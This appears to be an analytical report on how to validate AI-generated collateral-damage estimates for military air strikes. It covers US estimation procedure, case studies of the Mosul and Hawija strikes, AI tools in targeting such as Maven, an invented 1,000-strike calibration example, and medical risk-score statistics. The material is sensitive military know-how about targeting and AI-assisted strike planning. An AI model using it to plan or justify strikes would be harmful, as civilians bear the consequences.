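# Validating AI-generated collateral-damage estimates when only one party reports outcomes

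## What a collateral-damage estimate is and who reports the outcome

A collateral-damage estimate is a forecast of the harm an attack will do to civilians and to civilian objects such as homes, schools and water systems. Armed forces use these estimates to choose between weapons and to judge whether a strike would be lawful. In the US military, trained analysts produce them using a common written method, with help from software. An estimate is AI-generated if a learned model produces the final number or one of its inputs.

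Validating a collateral-damage estimate means comparing it with the damage that occurred. After an air strike, the attacker usually holds the estimate and also writes the first account of the damage. The people who know best who was in the building may be dead, displaced, or living under the control of the attacker's enemy. Any test of the estimates therefore has to begin by establishing who produces which record, and when.

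### The legal role of the estimate

The law of war allows some harm to civilians but limits it through the rule of proportionality. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", as quoted in a 2021 Defense Daily article on Pentagon policy. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which instructs US forces on how to estimate collateral damage, contains much the same test.

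Both halves of the comparison, civilian harm and military gain, are predictions made before the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require "feasible" precautions, meaning practicable ones given the information reasonably available at the time. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it kills fifty people whose presence nobody could have discovered. If the commander expected fifty deaths for a trivial gain, the strike may have been unlawful even if nobody died.

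The estimate supplies only the expected civilian harm, which must then be weighed against the military advantage. Validation can show whether forecasts of three deaths tend to be accurate, but not whether three deaths are excessive for a given target. Accuracy still affects lawfulness, because a commander who has seen good evidence that the estimates are typically half the true toll can no longer treat the figure on the worksheet as the harm to expect.

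### From proposed target to assessment of harm

In outline, a planned US strike leaves this trail:

| Stage | Record | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed target | Identification and location of the target, and of protected sites near it | Targeting and intelligence staff |
| Estimate | Collateral-damage estimate | A certified analyst, using tables and imagery from other agencies |
| Approval | Decision to strike, with any conditions | The commander with authority over that strike |
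| Attack | Mission reports and any video | The crew and the strike cell |
| Damage assessment | Judgement of the effect on the target and its surroundings | Analysts in the attacking force |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Finding on whether the strike harmed civilians, and how many | The attacking force, sometimes through an appointed investigator; outside bodies may make their own |

Only the last row has room for anyone other than the attacker.

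Two of these records have confusingly similar names in US usage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use collateral damage *estimate* to mean an approximate calculation made before the engagement, and collateral damage *assessment* to mean an analytical judgement, made afterwards, of how much damage occurred and with what effects. A validation study needs both for the same strike, in a form that lets someone match them. The ordinary damage assessment may not help much, because its main purpose is to determine whether the bomb destroyed the target. In 2021, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch was still asking whether a new Pentagon policy would make such assessments cover civilians, Defense Daily reported.

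One well-documented strike from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq shows how the link between an estimate and the reported outcome can be lost. The strike hit the al-Jadidah neighbourhood of west Mosul on 17 March 2017. The account in Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* (2021) relies largely on documents that US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, released in 2020.

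The target was two snipers on the second floor of a building, with Iraqi troops within 65 metres. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Planners made no estimate, formal or informal, for the building just before the strike. Brigadier General John Richardson, who held approval authority, said this was because the threat to the Iraqi troops was immediate and because pattern-of-life analysis (the study of how civilians use a place over time) had indicated a low probability that civilians were inside. The released documents conflict on whether the information available beforehand indicated a high risk. An aircraft dropped one guided bomb with a delayed fuse. According to the Pentagon's report, the bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died.

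Richardson had not known they were there. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that if Richardson had known, he would have judged proportionality very differently and refused the strike. Defense Daily wrote that Protocol I would not have made the attack illegal, but the scholar John Emery, whom it also consulted, called the strike negligent and disproportionate because the military had assumed away a risk that was plain from its own prior assessment and the logic of urban warfare. Both views depend on what the attackers should have expected, which the legal test emphasizes.

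A validation study that compared estimates with deaths for every strike with a completed estimate could leave out al-Jadidah, because nobody completed an estimate immediately before the bomb fell. That omission would make the method's record look better. The source of the error also matters, because knowledge of the bomb's blast would not have revealed the people or the explosives inside the building.

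### The published US method

The method begins with the no-strike list, a register of sites and other entities that the law protects from attack, including medical, educational, diplomatic and religious sites. Each regional command keeps the list for its own area. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, a school may lose its protection and become a lawful target if fighters use it to store weapons. A protected object near a target is called a "collateral object" if an attack might affect it, and much of the analysis is working out whether the weapon's effects will reach it.

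The Joint Chiefs of Staff organise the analysis around five questions, which in plain words are these:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there protected objects or people within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of attacking, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. How many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive for the expected advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

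The method has five levels of increasing detail, but analysts need not go through all of them for every strike. Level 1 is an initial analysis of the target and its surroundings. Level 2 is a general analysis, which in the 2015 text concerns precision-guided weapons. Level 3 adds weaponeering, the matching of weapon and fuse to target. Level 4 refines the result, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) places its table of techniques for reducing harm at this level. Level 5 is the casualty analysis. In the five-day course for US analysts described in the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), students practise on examples that are resolved at each level.

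The method produces a casualty estimate only at Level 5. A strike resolved at Level 2 has no such estimate, only an implied forecast that the concern has been dealt with. If civilians die in that strike, the forecast was wrong, and this is still an error by the method even though there is no number to check. Only the difficult strikes reach Level 5, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate the method is for the rest.

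Several agencies contribute to the Level 5 figure. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the population-density tables, which the instruction pairs with a casualty worksheet and casualty factors for different classes of weapon. The figure depends on both the physics of the weapon and an occupancy estimate, which is the number of civilians believed to be in or near the target at the time of attack. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that in 2003 his team took its Iraq figures from historical census data, and that the age of the data biased the models.

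The Joint Chiefs of Staff also have rules about whom to count. They include civilians inside a "dual-use" facility, such as a power station that serves both military and civilian purposes. They also include human shields whom an enemy has forced or tricked into place, and those whose status is unknown, unless the planners have found a way to protect them. They exclude voluntary shields, on the view that these people have joined the hostilities. A hospital or monitoring group that counts the dead afterwards may not apply the same exclusion, in which case the forecast and the count cover different groups of people.

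For some years the casualty estimate also determined who could approve a strike. If it exceeded a limit called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", someone more senior had to approve the strike. A small error in the estimate could therefore change who made the decision. Defense Daily reported that the limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. The Pentagon dropped the limits in 2018 because, its spokesman said, it had found them neither effective nor useful. Garlasco thought they had served little purpose because nobody had checked the numbers going into them.

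The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn of several limits in their own method. Common line-of-sight tools may not accurately reproduce the effects of weapons and fuses. The Joint Chiefs advise commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, but let a commander extend this to 180 days where intelligence shows no sign of change in nearby collateral objects. Imagery that old can show that a house exists, but it can hardly show how many people are inside at the time of a strike. The Joint Chiefs also acknowledge that no joint method of estimation existed for cyber operations and other attacks through information systems.

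The same instruction requires several bodies to validate tools and inputs. For instance, the technical group that publishes the weapons tables must validate the means of calculating how far a weapon's effects extend, and commands must verify nominations to the no-strike list. But the enclosure on responsibilities does not require any body to compare past casualty estimates with the deaths that followed.

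Both released texts have been superseded. The 2009 instruction merged two earlier documents, and the 2015 version, 3160.01B, rewrote Level 2 and added technical updates from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria. A later classified version, C, removed the cut-off values. The version in force is 3160.01E of 31 July 2024, which the Joint Targeting School cites in its 2026 syllabus. The syllabus keeps the five levels and the casualty worksheet, so the outline above still applies, though details may have changed.

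Central Command told Defense Daily that the estimation method is a deliberate process carried out by trained people, not an algorithm, and that its computer tools need their direct input. But according to a 2019 Air Force document, the joint community had mandated the use of the software tool, DCiDE, for this analysis.

### Predicted, actual and reported harm

*Predicted harm* is the harm forecast in the estimate. *Actual harm* is the harm the strike caused, whether or not anyone learns of it. *Reported harm* is the harm a named party says occurred. Validation aims to compare predicted harm with actual harm, but the evaluator nearly always has reported harm instead.

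Suppose the estimate for a strike is two civilian deaths, and five civilians die. The attacker has video of one body and reports one death. The local authorities report nine because they include two fighters and two people who died elsewhere that day. A monitoring group interviews neighbours and counts four. All three reports are wrong, though nobody has lied. The estimate looks too high against the attacker's report, because it is double that count. It looks too low against the other two, because it is half the monitors' count and less than a quarter of the authorities'.

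Only the attacker knows the aim point, the weapon, the time of impact and the estimate itself, but it often sees the result only from above. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, and the legal scholar Ryan Goodman explained in *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article, that a military may have full-motion video showing several dead civilians and be unaware of dozens more in the rubble. The problem gets worse in a campaign against buildings with few or no troops on the ground. An attacker can therefore report too low a number in good faith, apart from any motive to understate it.

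The side that suffers the attack has advantages the attacker lacks. Its rescuers dig out the bodies, its hospitals treat the wounded, and relatives know who is missing. But it may have reasons to exaggerate the toll, describe fighters as civilians, or conceal a strike that hit something valuable. Where an armed group controls the area, residents may not be free to contradict its account.

Third parties, such as United Nations missions and the monitoring organisation Airwars, control neither the aircraft nor the ground. They have less stake in whether a particular estimate was right, but they depend on access and witnesses. They also seldom see the attacker's forecast, so they can report the outcome but can seldom compare it with the estimate. Their counts can also be inaccurate. Lewis and Goodman wrote in Just Security that independent counts can tend to run too high for much the same reason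 that US counts run too low, which is that civilian casualties are hard to detect with the means available. The two kinds of count can differ widely.

Garlasco suggests that access depends partly on the will to get it. He told Defense Daily that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan conducted ground investigations until 2015, and that the Pentagon afterwards left the UN and private organisations to talk to victims and witnesses. He had investigated air strikes in hostile areas for the UN, and he saw no reason why the Pentagon, with far more money, could not do the same.

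### Whether anyone has tested the human method

An evaluator of AI-generated estimates would like to compare their accuracy with that of estimates made by trained people using the standard method. The accuracy of the human estimates is not publicly known, and people have argued about why for more than a decade.

In 2010 Lewis and Sarah Sewall completed the Joint Civilian Casualty Study for the Joint Staff. Defense Daily later reported that the study called for using real-world data to validate estimation tools and processes. In 2018 Lewis and Goodman wrote in Just Security that the formal process, though rigorous, had "never been calibrated with real world data". They proposed studying how well estimates match operational outcomes and in which kinds of situation they fail. Correcting the model would free commanders to act where it predicts too much harm and save lives where it predicts too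 little.

In 2021, Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily in reply that civilian casualties result from many factors, including the enemy's conduct, the circumstances of the operation and the military's other protective measures. He said it was therefore "generally not practical" to produce statistics that isolate how well one tool reduces casualties. The department added that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Lewis strongly disagreed. He wrote that such statistics were both practical and necessary, given the differences he and others had observed between predicted and actual outcomes.

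The two were partly answering different questions. Howard's is about cause. To learn how many lives a tool saves, one must know what would have happened without it, which is very hard. Checking calibration requires much less. For example, one can count how many of all the strikes with an estimate of zero killed civilians. The enemy's conduct may explain why an estimate was wrong, but one can still count the wrong estimates. Howard's point has some force in the narrower case where staff switch weapons after the analyst has finished. The outcome then belongs to a different strike from the one estimated, so a fair test has to use the last estimate made before the weapon was released.

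The lack of outcomes is a harder obstacle than the one Howard raised. In the same Defense Daily article, Garlasco explained that without ground investigations nobody checks anticipated deaths against actual ones, and that where someone might, incomplete investigations make the comparison meaningless. Lewis is right that the arithmetic is practical, but the study is practical only if someone first collects trustworthy outcomes, which costs money and sometimes requires access that an enemy controls. When Defense Daily asked him why nobody had done the work, Lewis said that it had no champion within the institution and no dedicated resources. He described it as one of scores of recommendations on civilian casualties that had not been carried out for the same reasons.

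Using the military's own reports in place of a proper record would not solve the problem. Lewis and Goodman described in Just Security a vicious circle in which commanders learn from low counts after strikes to expect too little harm, so the estimates made before the next strikes will presumably be too low as well. A model tuned to such counts could match them closely and still be wrong about the number of deaths.

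The claim that no test has taken place comes from critics, but one of them, Lewis, helped write the study that first recommended it. The Pentagon could have run a classified comparison. That is unlikely for the years before 2021, because the Pentagon's reply called such statistics impractical, and it would have had little reason to say so if it had them. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, also suggested to Defense Daily that no available data showed the process to be properly calibrated.

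Since then, a 2024 Joint Chiefs instruction on civilian harm has ordered reviews that could supply the missing comparison, but it is not established whether they have. The Joint Targeting School's 2026 course for analysts lists lessons on policy, weapons effects, each of the five levels and automation, but none on how earlier estimates compared with what happened. This is only weak evidence that no calibration study exists, because a qualification course is not where one would first appear. The omission does suggest that new analysts learn to apply the method correctly without learning how often a correct application gives the wrong number.

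## Stating what the machine estimate predicts

Before evaluators can score an AI-generated estimate, someone must write down which event it forecasts. Suppose a system shows a civilian risk of 4% for a strike on a workshop, and the strike wounds three passers-by but kills nobody. The forecast event happened if the 4% meant the chance of any civilian casualty, but not if it meant the chance of a civilian death. An evaluator who chooses the definition after seeing the results can make the system look better or worse.

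### Choosing the outcome

The size of a measured increase in civilian harm depends on which quantity is chosen. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the Pentagon introduced its AI targeting programme, Project Maven, there. The number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, and the share of strikes that killed or injured at least one civilian rose from roughly 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

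None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Shabibi notes that President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before, and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But a model that predicted total deaths could have had a quite different error over the same strikes from one that predicted whether anyone would be harmed.

The definition also has to settle who counts as a civilian and who decides. The status of the dead has to come from a source other than the system that made the estimate. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional account of an attack, built on technologies that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. In it, software scores each resident from 1 to 10 for likely membership of the enemy force and treats anyone at seven or above as a member. Later, a drone's software labels four people loading trucks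 as military-aged males because of their size and gait. If the same labels determined who among the dead was a civilian, a shopkeeper wrongly scored at seven would be missing from both the forecast and the count of civilian deaths, and the two would agree despite the error.

The estimate also needs to state its limits on distance and time, or state that it has none. If a system considers only buildings within 200 metres, its estimate does not cover a person killed by falling masonry at 300 metres. Someone who dies of burns three weeks after a strike counts as a death if the time window is thirty days, but as an injury if it is seven.

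How an evaluator tests an estimate depends on its form. The evaluator counts the strikes that killed civilians to test a probability that at least one civilian will die, and adds up the deaths to test an expected number. A range such as "zero to five" means little unless the developer says how often the true figure should fall inside it. Similarly, no number of deaths can prove "low risk" wrong until someone defines "low" as a frequency.

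### Occupancy, damage and death

A casualty figure for a building combines the occupancy estimate, the chance that the weapon severely damages the structure, and the chance that a person inside dies if it does. In the simplest case:

expected deaths = people present × chance of severe damage × chance of death given severe damage

Suppose ten civilians are in a house, the strike has a 20% chance of collapsing it, and each person has a 50% chance of dying if it collapses. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, but the probability of at least one death is just under 20%. In 80% of such strikes the house stays up and nobody dies. When it does collapse, five people die on average, and the chance that all ten survive is only about one in a thousand.

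The ten people share a roof, so their risks are not independent. Treating them as independent, each with a 10% chance of dying, would wrongly put the chance that all ten survive at 35% (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) and the chance of at least one death at 65%. Uncertainty about occupancy also changes the probability. If the house holds twenty people half the time and is empty otherwise, the expected number of deaths is still 1, but the probability of any death falls to about 10%. An evaluator therefore cannot work out the probability of a death from the expected number alone.

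A fuller calculation repeats this for each level of damage and each nearby building, and adds the people in the open. It also accounts for factors that vary together. At night, for example, more people are at home and fewer of them have time to take cover.

AI can enter the estimate through the occupancy figure. Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, can largely automate counting the people and vehicles in an image, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But the count includes only people visible from above, so a further step is needed to estimate how many are indoors, and that step can introduce its own errors even if the count is perfect.

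Damage to the structure depends mainly on physics. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), covers the 2025 fiscal year and describes how engineers set off munitions in the ground and beneath a two-storey structure, then used the data to improve predictions of debris, craters and blast pressure. Those predictions feed DCiDE, the US estimation software. The only use of AI that DOT&E mentions is in a tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict suggested that AI could model damage to infrastructure more accurately and take more account of local building materials and terrain, but she was describing a possible use.

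There seems to be less evidence on the chance of death given damage. DOT&E reports that the military and the University of Virginia have been developing a model of brain injury from large blasts to support collateral-damage estimation. The first software was ready in 2025, with verification and validation planned for 2026. The model's stated purpose is to judge the risk to friendly troops near a strike, and the effects of a blast on nearby soldiers are a poor guide to its effects on civilians under a collapsed concrete floor.

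### Searches, summaries and forecasts

Software can contribute to an estimate without forecasting anything. The best-documented example is the Collateral Concern Check Framework, made by Palantir, the main contractor for Maven. Palantir engineer Arnav Jagasia told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it runs a "radial search", which checks lists of places for any within a certain distance of a proposed target. It always checks the no-strike list. The user chooses the other lists, the radius, and how many times to run the check.

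The result is a set of schools, hospitals, homes or other places where civilians might be. An empty result means that no listed site lies within the radius. It does not mean that the chance of a death is zero, because the search does not estimate that chance. A wider radius could change the result even if nothing changed on the ground. An evaluator can test the search without a strike by taking a town with a reliable map and counting how many of its schools the search misses. This is a useful test of the lists, but it does not measure how often people die.

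A learned model can still supply data to the search. Palantir's Target Workbench has optional AI that scans sources for signs of civilians, including people who are only passing through. Users confirm or reject each detection, and later checks can include those they confirm. A casualty figure that depended on those detections would be AI-generated, even though the search itself involves no learning.

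In observations on its own *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes rule-based tools, which always give the same output for the same input, from machine-learning tools, which derive their own rules from training data and work with probabilities. A paper's title does not always make clear which kind of tool it describes. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) sets out formal rules for judging the side effects of attacks on an enemy's AI systems. One rule calls for mitigation if the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and the severity is "Severe", but someone has to supply that probability. Maathuis and Cools wrote the rules by hand and demonstrated them on one virtual cyber operation, so there is no learned forecast to check for accuracy.

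Language models produce another kind of output. CSIS reports that those in Maven let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can find patterns across thousands of detections. Suppose an analyst asks about a neighbourhood and the model answers that civilian presence "appears limited". An evaluator can check that answer against the reports the model drew on, but if those reports were wrong, an accurate summary of them will be wrong too. Even an answer of "about 5%" is hard to test as a forecast unless the developer has fixed the question, the inputs and the model version, so that the model produces the number in the same way for every strike.

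Public evidence from 2026 does not show that Maven forecasts civilian deaths. CSIS describes object detection and an algorithm that ranks aircraft and other strike assets, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The platform also displays information about civilian populations. Palantir's documentation does not include predicting civilian harm among its six listed baseline capabilities, though the list is not exhaustive. The performance figures in the press are mostly about speed. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once the system included language models. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). An evaluator should first ask the owner of such a system for an example of the number to be tested.

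### Harm that the definition leaves out

In 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. Munitions inside exploded and destroyed hundreds of buildings in the surrounding residential area, and an estimated 70 civilians died, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The peace organisation PAX puts the number of civilian deaths at 85 or more in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

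The strike did have a collateral-damage estimate. The chief of targets at US Central Command later insisted that it had followed procedure and that his staff had spent hours preparing and revising it, The Intercept (2022) reported. Dutch military chiefs went ahead despite a warning that the impact could exceed the official estimate, according to documents described in DutchNews.nl's *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (2020). The ministry judged the expected knock-on effect "not excessive given the expected military advantage". Its own investigation in 2016 found that the Dutch officer who could veto the strike had known of this possibility, Airwars reported.

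An independent commission under the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager then spent more than four years on the case. Its task was to determine why the strike had resulted in civilian casualties (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). The commission found that the strike had involved calculated risks and relied heavily on limited American intelligence, according to NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths*. The site held more explosives than the Dutch had expected. This suggests that the problem lay more in what the planners knew and chose to accept about the building's contents than in how they calculated the bombs' effects.

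Officers who expect that the damage may exceed the estimate are treating it as a forecast of something narrower than the total harm. If the estimate covered only the direct effects of the bombs, it could have been accurate at Hawija. The strike would then count as a success for the method in a validation study that used the same definition, but as a severe failure in one that included everything the strike set off.

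The evaluator can record the cause of each death and score the forecast both with and without deaths from explosives that nobody knew about, as long as nobody presents the narrower score as the rate of civilian harm. Leaving those deaths out makes it easier to see whether the blast model works, because engineers cannot calculate the effect of unknown explosives. Including them matters because the commander has to weigh the harm expected from the attack, and secondary explosions kill residents too. Hawija is not an exception that a study could reasonably set aside. The Pentagon concluded that the explosives in the house at al-Jadidah had more than four times the explosive weight of the American bomb, Connecticut Public (2017) reported.

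An estimate may also rest on the assumption that the planners have identified the target correctly. A month into the 2026 war, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role in a strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed over 170 people, mainly children. If planners mistake a school for a military building, their casualty forecast may be close to zero and still be reasonable for the building they had in mind. Defining the prediction to exclude mistaken targets would drop such a strike from the test.

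### Numbers that only look like expectations

Even an estimate stated as a plain number of deaths may not predict the average. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models act as nations in a simulated air war and measured how much civilian harm they would tolerate. He gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a casualty value by averaging the deaths from the three deadliest events that clearly matched it in a database of conflict deaths from 2015 to 2024.

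The three hospital events had 100, 60 and 471 deaths, with a mean of 210 and a median of 100. The event with 471 deaths accounts for most of the difference, and without it the mean would be 80.

The larger problem with using the 210 as a forecast is selection, because strikes that killed few people or nobody could not enter the calculation. If a hundred hospital strikes had included these three and ninety-seven without a death, the average would have been about six. Drinkall describes the values as "expected" casualties in one place and as upper bounds in another. The second description is closer, but the 210 is not a true upper bound either, since it is the average of three events and one of them exceeded it.

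Drinkall warns that the values are sensitive to outliers and don't account for factors like population density and time of day, and he asks readers to treat them as relative indicators. That is defensible for comparing models inside a game, but the values need care even there. The main table lists 86 deaths for a refugee camp, while the appendix lists 64 and assigns the 86 to schools. One event in Congo, with ten deaths, contributes to the values for both ports and telecom hubs. Readers couldn't detect these problems from the number alone, so a written definition should state how the developer obtained the number and from which cases.

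### An invented case of 1,000 strikes

In a hypothetical example, an armed force carries out 1,000 air strikes over a year. Before each one, a machine-learning model gives the probability that the strike will kill at least one civilian. The force freezes this forecast before releasing the weapon, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The 1,000 probabilities average 4%.

The written definition in the invented case classes a strike as harmful if it kills at least one civilian within thirty days, at any distance, whether through the weapon, a collapsing building or a secondary explosion. Mistaken targets count. A person whose status remains unknown counts as a civilian. Injuries and property damage do not count. Excluding them keeps the arithmetic simple, but means the test cannot show whether the model forecasts them well.

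The expected number of harmful strikes is the sum of the probabilities, which is 1,000 × 0.04, or 40. The individual forecasts can differ. For example, 800 strikes at 1%, 150 at 8% and 50 at 40% would contribute 8, 12 and 20 harmful strikes, for the same total of 40. This total does not predict the number of deaths, which could be 40, or several hundred if one of the strikes resembled Hawija.

The 1,000 cases in the invented example also include only strikes that went ahead. If commanders cancelled most proposals with a forecast above 50%, the results would be poor evidence of how the model performs in that range.

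Each strike needs a record with at least these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Strike identifier | One number that links the forecast, the mission report and every later account of harm |
| Model version | The exact model and settings, including any language model that supplies an input |
| Inputs | Imagery, lists, search radius and occupancy estimate, each with its date |
| Forecast | The model's own probability, and the time at which the force froze it |
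| Human changes | Detections that an analyst rejected or added, and any change to the final figure |
| Final attack | Weapon, fuse, aim point and time of impact |
| Outcome | Deaths according to each named party, or "unknown" where nobody has looked |
| Circumstances of death | Place, date and cause, including any secondary explosion |

Some of these fields already have a counterpart in US practice. DOT&E describes a database that collects mission reports, weapon data and video from strikes. It also describes a plan to pass each strike's identification number to another system so that the strike can be tracked through the later assessment. All of that material comes from the attacker, so the outcome field would still need other sources.

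The model version matters because a system can change mid-campaign. CSIS reports that Maven's language-model functions have run on Anthropic's Claude, and that in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Forecasts made before and after such a switch come from different systems, and pooling them could hide one system's failure if the other performed well.

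The field for human changes shows whether the evaluator is testing the model alone or the model together with its users. The reporter Katrina Manson described to GZERO Media an army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. If analysts in the invented force did the same, the corrected forecasts would be almost identical to the raw ones, and the evaluator could see this in the record.

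When an attack happens can matter as much as the weapon used. Just Security described another coalition strike, on a building that intelligence had identified as temporary housing for ISIS members and their families. The attack came seven weeks after the collateral-damage estimate. By then the ISIS members appeared to have left, and two other families were moving out to escape nearby bombing. The strike killed everyone in the building. In the invented case, a change of weapon, aim point or time therefore requires a new forecast, which replaces the old one in the test.

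## How medical risk scores are calibrated and validated

A clinical risk score uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of a disease or other event. Testing a score poses the same statistical problem as the invented case of 1,000 strikes, because each case has a forecast probability and an outcome that either occurs or doesn't. Medical statisticians have developed tests that compare the two, and these apply to any forecast of a yes-or-no event. But the tests need the kind of outcome records that hospitals can often produce and armed forces usually can't.

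### Building a score

Developers of a risk score first choose the outcome it will predict and the time horizon. QRISK2, a British score, gives the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, while a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may cover only the next few hours. They also fix the moment of prediction, because the score may use only information a doctor would have by then.

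Next, researchers choose patients who resemble those doctors will use the score on. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. ADNEX is for women already scheduled for surgery, so its probabilities may not be accurate for women whose doctors decided against an operation.

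The traditional way to fit a score is logistic regression, which works with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and a probability of 10% has a logit of about −2.2. The model gives each risk factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors to get the patient's logit, and converts that back into a probability. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed outcomes most likely. Machine-learning methods replace the sum with a more flexible function, but evaluators can test their probabilities the same way.

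A flexible model trained on too few patients will also fit chance patterns in its data, which statisticians call overfitting. If three of the four left-handed patients happened to fall ill, for example, the model may treat left-handedness as a danger. An overfitted model's predictions for new patients are too high for those at high risk and too low for those at low risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, suggest simpler models or penalised regression, which pulls the weights towards zero. They consider it reasonable to develop no model at all when the data set is small.

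Developers can use bootstrapping to estimate how much overfitting has inflated a model's measured performance. They draw a random sample from their own patients, allowing repeats, refit the model on it, and compare its performance on that sample with its performance on the original group. The average gap over many repeats is the estimate. This is internal validation, because every patient comes from the population used to develop the model. External validation tests the finished model on cases from a different place, time or population. Researchers did this for ADNEX with data from 894 women from 2015 to 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

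### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The simplest test of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio:

O:E = events that occurred ÷ sum of the predicted probabilities

The ADNEX predictions for the 894 women added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, or 1.23 times as many. Internal validation can't reveal this kind of error, because fitting makes the average prediction match the event rate in the developers' own data.

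A ratio of 1 can still conceal errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too low for mild cases and too high for severe ones. Evaluators therefore also fit this equation:

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Statisticians estimate the calibration intercept with the slope fixed at 1. A positive intercept means the predictions are too low overall, and a negative one means they are too high. To get the calibration slope, they estimate the intercept and slope together. The ideal intercept is 0 and the ideal slope is 1. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which means the actual odds of cancer were about 2.2 times the predicted odds. Its slope of 0.93 suggests that the spread of the predictions was about right.

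A calibration slope below 1 is typical of overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease whose slope was 0.63 on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. If the slope were the only error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of 80%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 20%. The Innsbruck intercept was −1.04, so the predictions were also too high overall. This happened even though 44% of the Innsbruck patients had the disease, compared with 31% of those used to build the model, so an evaluator cannot infer from the event rate alone which way a model will err.

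A calibration curve shows more detail than the intercept and slope. It plots predicted risk against the observed frequency of the event, either for groups of patients with similar predictions or as a smooth line. The curve can depart from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test reduces the comparison to a single p-value, but Van Calster's groups advise against it in both papers. A poorly calibrated model can pass the test in a small study because there is too little data to detect the error, and the p-value does not show whether the predictions are too high or too low.

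Discrimination is a separate property. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of patients with the event whom a threshold flags against the share without it whom the same threshold flags wrongly, for every possible threshold. The area can also be calculated by pairing each patient who had the event with each patient who did not:

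AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant, scored 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change that score, as Van Calster and colleagues pointed out in 2024, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to have a risk below 1%.

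In a validation on 2 million British patients, a version of the older Framingham score had an AUC of 0.776, slightly higher than QRISK2's 0.771. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% treatment threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

The Brier score combines both properties:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

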